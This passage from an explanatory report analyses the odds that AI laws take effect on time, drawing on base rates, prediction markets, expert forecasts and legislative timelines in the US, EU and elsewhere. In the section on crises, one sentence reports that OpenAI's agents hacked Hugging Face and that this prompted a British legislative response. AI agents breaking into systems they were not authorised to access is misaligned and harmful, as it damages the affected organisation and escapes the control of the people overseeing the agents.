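The forecaster's job is then to estimate whether somebody will stop the rule. Suppose that an enacted duty faces a 20% chance of postponement, a 5% chance of repeal, a 10% chance that a court blocks it and a 20% chance that no enforcer is ready. If these threats are independent, the probability that the duty binds on time is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 55%. The true figure is somewhat higher because several threats often affect the same rules, leaving more of the others untouched. In Colorado,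 for example, the parties who jointly asked to suspend the xAI case noted that legislators might soon replace the law, according to Bloomberg Government.

Even after enactment, a requirement won't take effect by default if the statute leaves the start date to a minister or the details to a rule that nobody has written. Some provisions of British Acts are still not in force decades after enactment because ministers never brought them into force.

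Time matters too, because opponents can use every extra month. If a law runs a 2% risk of postponement each month, its date survives six months with a probability of 89%, two years with 62% and three years with 48%. Thirteen duties from well-known AI rules fit this pattern, measured by the time between the final text and the first date of application:

| Notice | Applied on the first date | Postponed or dropped |
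|---|---|---|
| A year or less | EU bans; California's SB 53; China's generative AI measures; China's labelling measures; India's synthetic media rules | US chip export rule |
| More than a year | EU duties on general-purpose models; EU transparency duties; South Korea's AI Basic Act, with fines deferred | EU high-risk rules for listed uses; EU high-risk rules for products; Colorado's 2024 act; New York City's hiring law |

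Eight of the thirteen dates held: five of the six with a year's notice or less, and three of the seven with more. All three laws on automated decisions about people slipped. These are famous cases, not a random sample, and rules in trouble attract more attention, so the share of all dates that slip may be lower. Long notice may also be a sign of a demanding rule rather than a cause of delay, since legislators allow more time for demanding rules and companies have the most reason to fight them.

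Companies have to decide whether to prepare for a rule before they know if it will take effect on time. On 28 April 2026, three months before the EU's high-risk AI rules were due, negotiators failed after 12 hours of talks to agree on postponing them. Casovan, in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, then asked whether companies should stop planning for an extension and treat August as the real deadline. One way to decide is to compare costs. If preparing now costs €100,000 and being caught unready would cost €400,000, a company should prepare whenever the chance that the date holds is above 25%, even if it expects a postponement.

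### Base rates

A chain of guesses needs a check from outside, such as a base rate, the share of similar past cases that ended in a given way. For bills, the shares are small:

| Bills | Introduced | Became law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2021–22 | 17,823 | 365 | 2.0% |
| US Congress, 2023–24 | 19,315 | 275 | 1.4% |
| State AI bills, 2024 | 634 | 99 | 15.6% |
| State AI bills, 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% |
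| State AI bills affecting private companies, 2025 | 210 | 20 | 9.5% |

The congressional figures come from *US Congress Legislature*, a page on the bill-tracking service LegiScan. The Congress of 2023–24 passed the fewest laws since at least the 1980s, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024), so forecasts based on it may be too low. The next Congress was not obviously faster. It passed 101 laws in its first 534 days, according to Legis1's *The 119th Congress* (2026), though earlier Congresses had nearly doubled their totals between that point and the end.

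Counting bills one by one understates how often their contents become law. UVA Today's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?* quotes researchers who found that hundreds more bills passed in 2023–24 inside larger packages. The Center for Effective Lawmaking (2025), which scores members of Congress, therefore gives sponsors credit when substantial parts of their bills end up in other laws. Counts of introduced bills can also mislead. One Arizona congressman introduced 521 funding bills on a single day, none of which advanced, and the centre counts them as one.

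The first two state rows come from MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, which counts anything related to AI. The last state row comes from Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), which tracked only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, so it is the better starting point for forecasting a duty on developers. The 2026 figures are only partial. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 109 AI laws and 28 data centre laws by 1 July, slightly behind the previous year's pace. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reported more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states. Dividing 109 by 1,500 gives about 7%, but the two groups define an AI bill differently and some legislatures were still in session.

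Enactment rates also vary widely around the average from state to state, so a forecaster should start with the state's own record if it is long enough. Across the five most common topics in 2025, New York considered 76 AI bills and passed relatively few, while Texas considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter of them, according to AEI's *More than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*.

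There is almost no record from which to forecast federal pre-emption. Three attempts since the spring of 2025 have ended, and none produced a law. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to that record, which gives the next attempt a one in five chance. That is a reasonable starting estimate, which should be adjusted for evidence about the particular bill.

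#### How often AI frameworks are binding

Many announcements never aim at a binding rule, so the forecaster should first ask what kind of instrument the government is likely to choose. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) compared 135 countries and jurisdictions. A researcher in each one answered a survey of up to 382 questions using public evidence from November 2023 to September 2025, and a separate team reviewed the answers. For each of 17 policy areas, such as children's rights, safety and public procurement, the researchers recorded whether a national law, policy or strategy covered it, whether that framework was binding, and whether the government had acted on it.

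The published score in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) combines these findings with the work of civil society groups and background conditions such as the rule of law, and deducts points where a government itself uses AI in unacceptable ways. So the raw counts are more useful for forecasting than the score.

Adams and colleagues found that 164 of 215 recent AI-related frameworks, about three in four, were non-binding. When they counted each policy area covered by a framework as a separate case, 78% of cases in developing economies were non-binding, compared with 42% in developed ones. They found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases worldwide and 45% in developing economies. Much of this implementation was modest. Seventy countries had held training courses or workshops under their frameworks, but only 28 had set up an independent oversight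 body.

The index inflates its count of binding rules by counting the EU's AI Act separately for each of the 21 member states studied, and in several policy areas. The Act accounts for 51 of the 76 gains in enforceability since the previous edition in 2024. The index also classes a framework as binding by its legal type, so it includes parts of the Act that have since been postponed to 2027 and 2028. For a forecaster who uses the stricter four tests, the one-in-four figure is therefore closer to an upper limit than a neutral estimate.

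### How forecasters have done

Crowds on forecasting sites have a good record on AI policy, but most of the questions they got right were easy by the end. The table gives the last forecast available for each one:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A US law substantively regulating AI before 2026 | 1% | No |
| A Senate budget bill with a moratorium on state AI rules before 2026 | 3% | No |
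| A moratorium of five years or more in the 2025 budget law | 0.1% | No |
| Rules on foundation models in the EU's AI Act | 99% | Yes |
| Date on which the EU would pass the AI Act | 30 May 2024 | 21 May 2024 |

The first question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, had the most careful wording. It counted only laws that mentioned AI explicitly and created binding requirements, not executive orders or research funding. The Take It Down Act, signed that May, covers AI-made intimate images, but the question's background text already excluded it on the grounds that it did not regulate AI systems. Under looser wording that counted the act, a forecast of 1% would have been badly wrong.

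Timing makes the two moratorium forecasts look better than they are. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) would have counted a moratorium of any length, even one tied to federal money. Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) opened on 30 June 2025, one day before the Senate removed the provision, and the crowd's 0.1% forecast dates from after that vote.

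The European questions have the same weakness. In December 2021, PhilippSchoenegger (2021) asked Metaculus users *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* Their final forecast was off by only nine days, but by then Parliament had already approved the text and only the Council's vote remained. RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) posted *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* in October 2023. The next month France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for such models, so a forecast from that autumn would be a much better test than the final 99%.

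Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. A 1% forecast of something that doesn't happen scores 0.0001. But someone who answered 0% to every question about new federal AI laws in 2025 would have scored even better without following the news. To show skill, a crowd has to beat a simple rule like that on forecasts made long before the outcome. Metaculus's spot scoring allows this comparison by using the crowd's forecast at one set moment. For the question about the AI Act's date, that moment came two days after the question opened.

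#### Open questions for 2026

Forecasts from the middle of a question's life are more informative, since the outcome was still in doubt:

| Question | What would count | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Federal pre-emption (Manifold) | A law that overrides or penalises state AI rules | 38% in November 2025; 24% in March 2026 |
| AI regulation becomes law (Kalshi) | Limits on making, training, using or trading language models | 32% in March 2026 |
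| AI safety statute or executive order (Manifold) | A new safety requirement on a private company | 37% in January 2026; 26% in May |
| Federal AI safety bill (Polymarket) | An enacted bill | 13% on 30 May 2026 |

The November figure for pre-emption is from an earlier copy of Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, and the Polymarket price is from Miller (2026), in *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*. The two safety questions had similar aims, but their prices were 13 points apart in May. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* also counts executive orders, so it can resolve yes in two ways. If a statute had a 13% chance and the two ways were independent, a total of 26% would imply about a 15% chance of a suitable order. President Trump signed an AI order three days after the date of the Polymarket price, but it led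 to a voluntary review of models, which does not seem to meet the condition of a new requirement.

Prediction markets with few traders deserve less weight. The January figure of 37% came from a separate Manifold market with three traders. The May market had 34 traders, still few enough for one confident person to move the price.

#### Named experts

AI policy experts have published forecasts more often in words than in numbers. In late 2025 a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI wrote that the talks on federal pre-emption would most likely produce nothing, and that an attempt to use the defence bill would probably fail. Congress left pre-emption out of the defence bill weeks later, and the wider talks had still produced no result a year on.

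Experts in Europe foresaw the delay but were less accurate about its scope. By June 2025, Inside Global Tech's *European Commission hints at delaying the AI Act* (2025) described how a short law could postpone the Act's deadlines, as the EU had recently done with other laws. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* (2025) predicted that the duties on general-purpose models and the high-risk rules would most probably both be delayed by 12 to 24 months. Some high-risk rules were delayed by 12 months and others by 16, while the duties on general-purpose models applied on time. A single forecast for the whole Act could not have been right, because its parts had different opponents and different reasons for delay.

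Modulos (2026), a company that sells AI compliance software, published rough odds after the talks collapsed on 28 April 2026. It gave about a 30% chance to a quick deal at the meeting planned for 13 May and about 25% to a late one under the next Council presidency. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, as Proskauer's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported. That doesn't prove the odds were wrong, since events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. Because Modulos put numbers on specific scenarios, others could check its forecast.

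Experts sometimes combine several events in one prediction. State of AI's *Federal vs State AI Regulation* tracks a prediction that Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. The full prediction required Trump to issue the ban, someone to challenge it, and the Court to hear the case and rule against him. Trump's December 2025 order did not itself ban state AI laws.

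Questions about enforcement need equally careful wording. In one Manifold question on the EU's AI Act, a binding order to withdraw, change or correct an AI system counts regardless of any appeal, but informal guidance and warnings without legal force don't. That would be a good test for the last stage in the chain. For duties that national authorities enforce, forecasters can also count how many governments have designated those authorities. According to Forkast (2026), slow designation was the main reason for the EU's postponement.

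### Legal time and technical time

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and all its high-risk rules will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's research service. The gap is seven years and three months, 12 months longer than originally planned. A law proposed in January 2027 and moving at the same pace would apply in full in April 2034.

Some of it would affect AI developers much sooner. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied a little over four years after the Act was proposed, and the power to fine their developers after five. California's SB 53 took effect about 23 months after the February 2024 introduction of SB 1047, which was vetoed. The Indian and Chinese ministries took about four months to turn published drafts into binding rules on AI media and chatbots.

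Forecasts of AI progress have moved towards the short end of that range. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Other forecasters expect such systems much later. If the group is right, even a bill with California's timetable would take effect too late unless legislators had already introduced it.

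A safety researcher needs to know the chance that a rule binds before a certain kind of system exists, and both dates are uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that the system has a 50% chance of arriving at the end of 2027, a 25% chance at the end of 2029 and a 25% chance at the end of 2033. Suppose also that the rule's chances of binding by those dates are 5%, 20% and 40%, respectively. The chance that it binds in time is 0.5 × 5% + 0.25 × 20% + 0.25 × 40%, or 17.5%. A forecast that the rule has a 40% chance of binding by 2033 would be accurate but wouldn't answer the researcher's question.

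The comparison is more favorable for laws already in force. California's SB 53 applies to any new model above its computing threshold, so legislators do not have to start again for each generation of AI. But the law has to describe the danger well enough to cover systems that did not exist when it was written, and an official has to be able to update the text when it no longer fits.

### When a crisis speeds things up

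Historical averages can mislead in an emergency. The US Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Britain's Coronavirus Act took six days from introduction to Royal Assent in March 2020. A serious AI disaster could plausibly speed up a frontier AI law in the same way, and a forecast based on the 2% base rate would then be far too low.

Both laws mainly gave more power to authorities that already existed. After the financial crisis, lawmakers had to design new duties for private companies, which took longer. President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed. Regulators then had to write hundreds of rules, and they missed many of the deadlines. Mandatory testing of AI models is closer to Dodd-Frank, since it needs test methods and people who can run them.

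Lawmakers have responded to smaller AI scandals with moderate speed. The EU's ban on nudifier apps began to apply 11 months after the Grok scandal, because legislators could add it to a law they were already negotiating. British ministers tabled their AI clause three months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, but it was not yet law in early December.

Emergencies can delay rules too. In April 2020, a month before its new medical device rules were due to apply, the EU postponed them by a year because manufacturers and health authorities were busy with the pandemic. An AI disaster could similarly persuade a government to delay rules for its AI developers because it needs their help.

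The model can include the effect of a crisis. Suppose a disaster raised the first four chances in the first table to 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and left the fifth at 0.6 because regulators would still need staff. The rule would then have a 27% chance of binding on time. If such a disaster has a 20% chance of happening early enough to matter, the overall forecast is 0.2 × 27% + 0.8 × 7.6%, or about 11%. The possibility of a crisis therefore justifies a higher estimate, but on these numbers the odds are still roughly eight to one against.

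Legislators in a hurry tend to use a text that already exists, so unfinished bills matter more than the rate at which they pass suggests. The FRONTIER Act could be that text in Washington. Britain's committee has published a list of gaps, but nobody there has drafted a full frontier AI bill that ministers could use.
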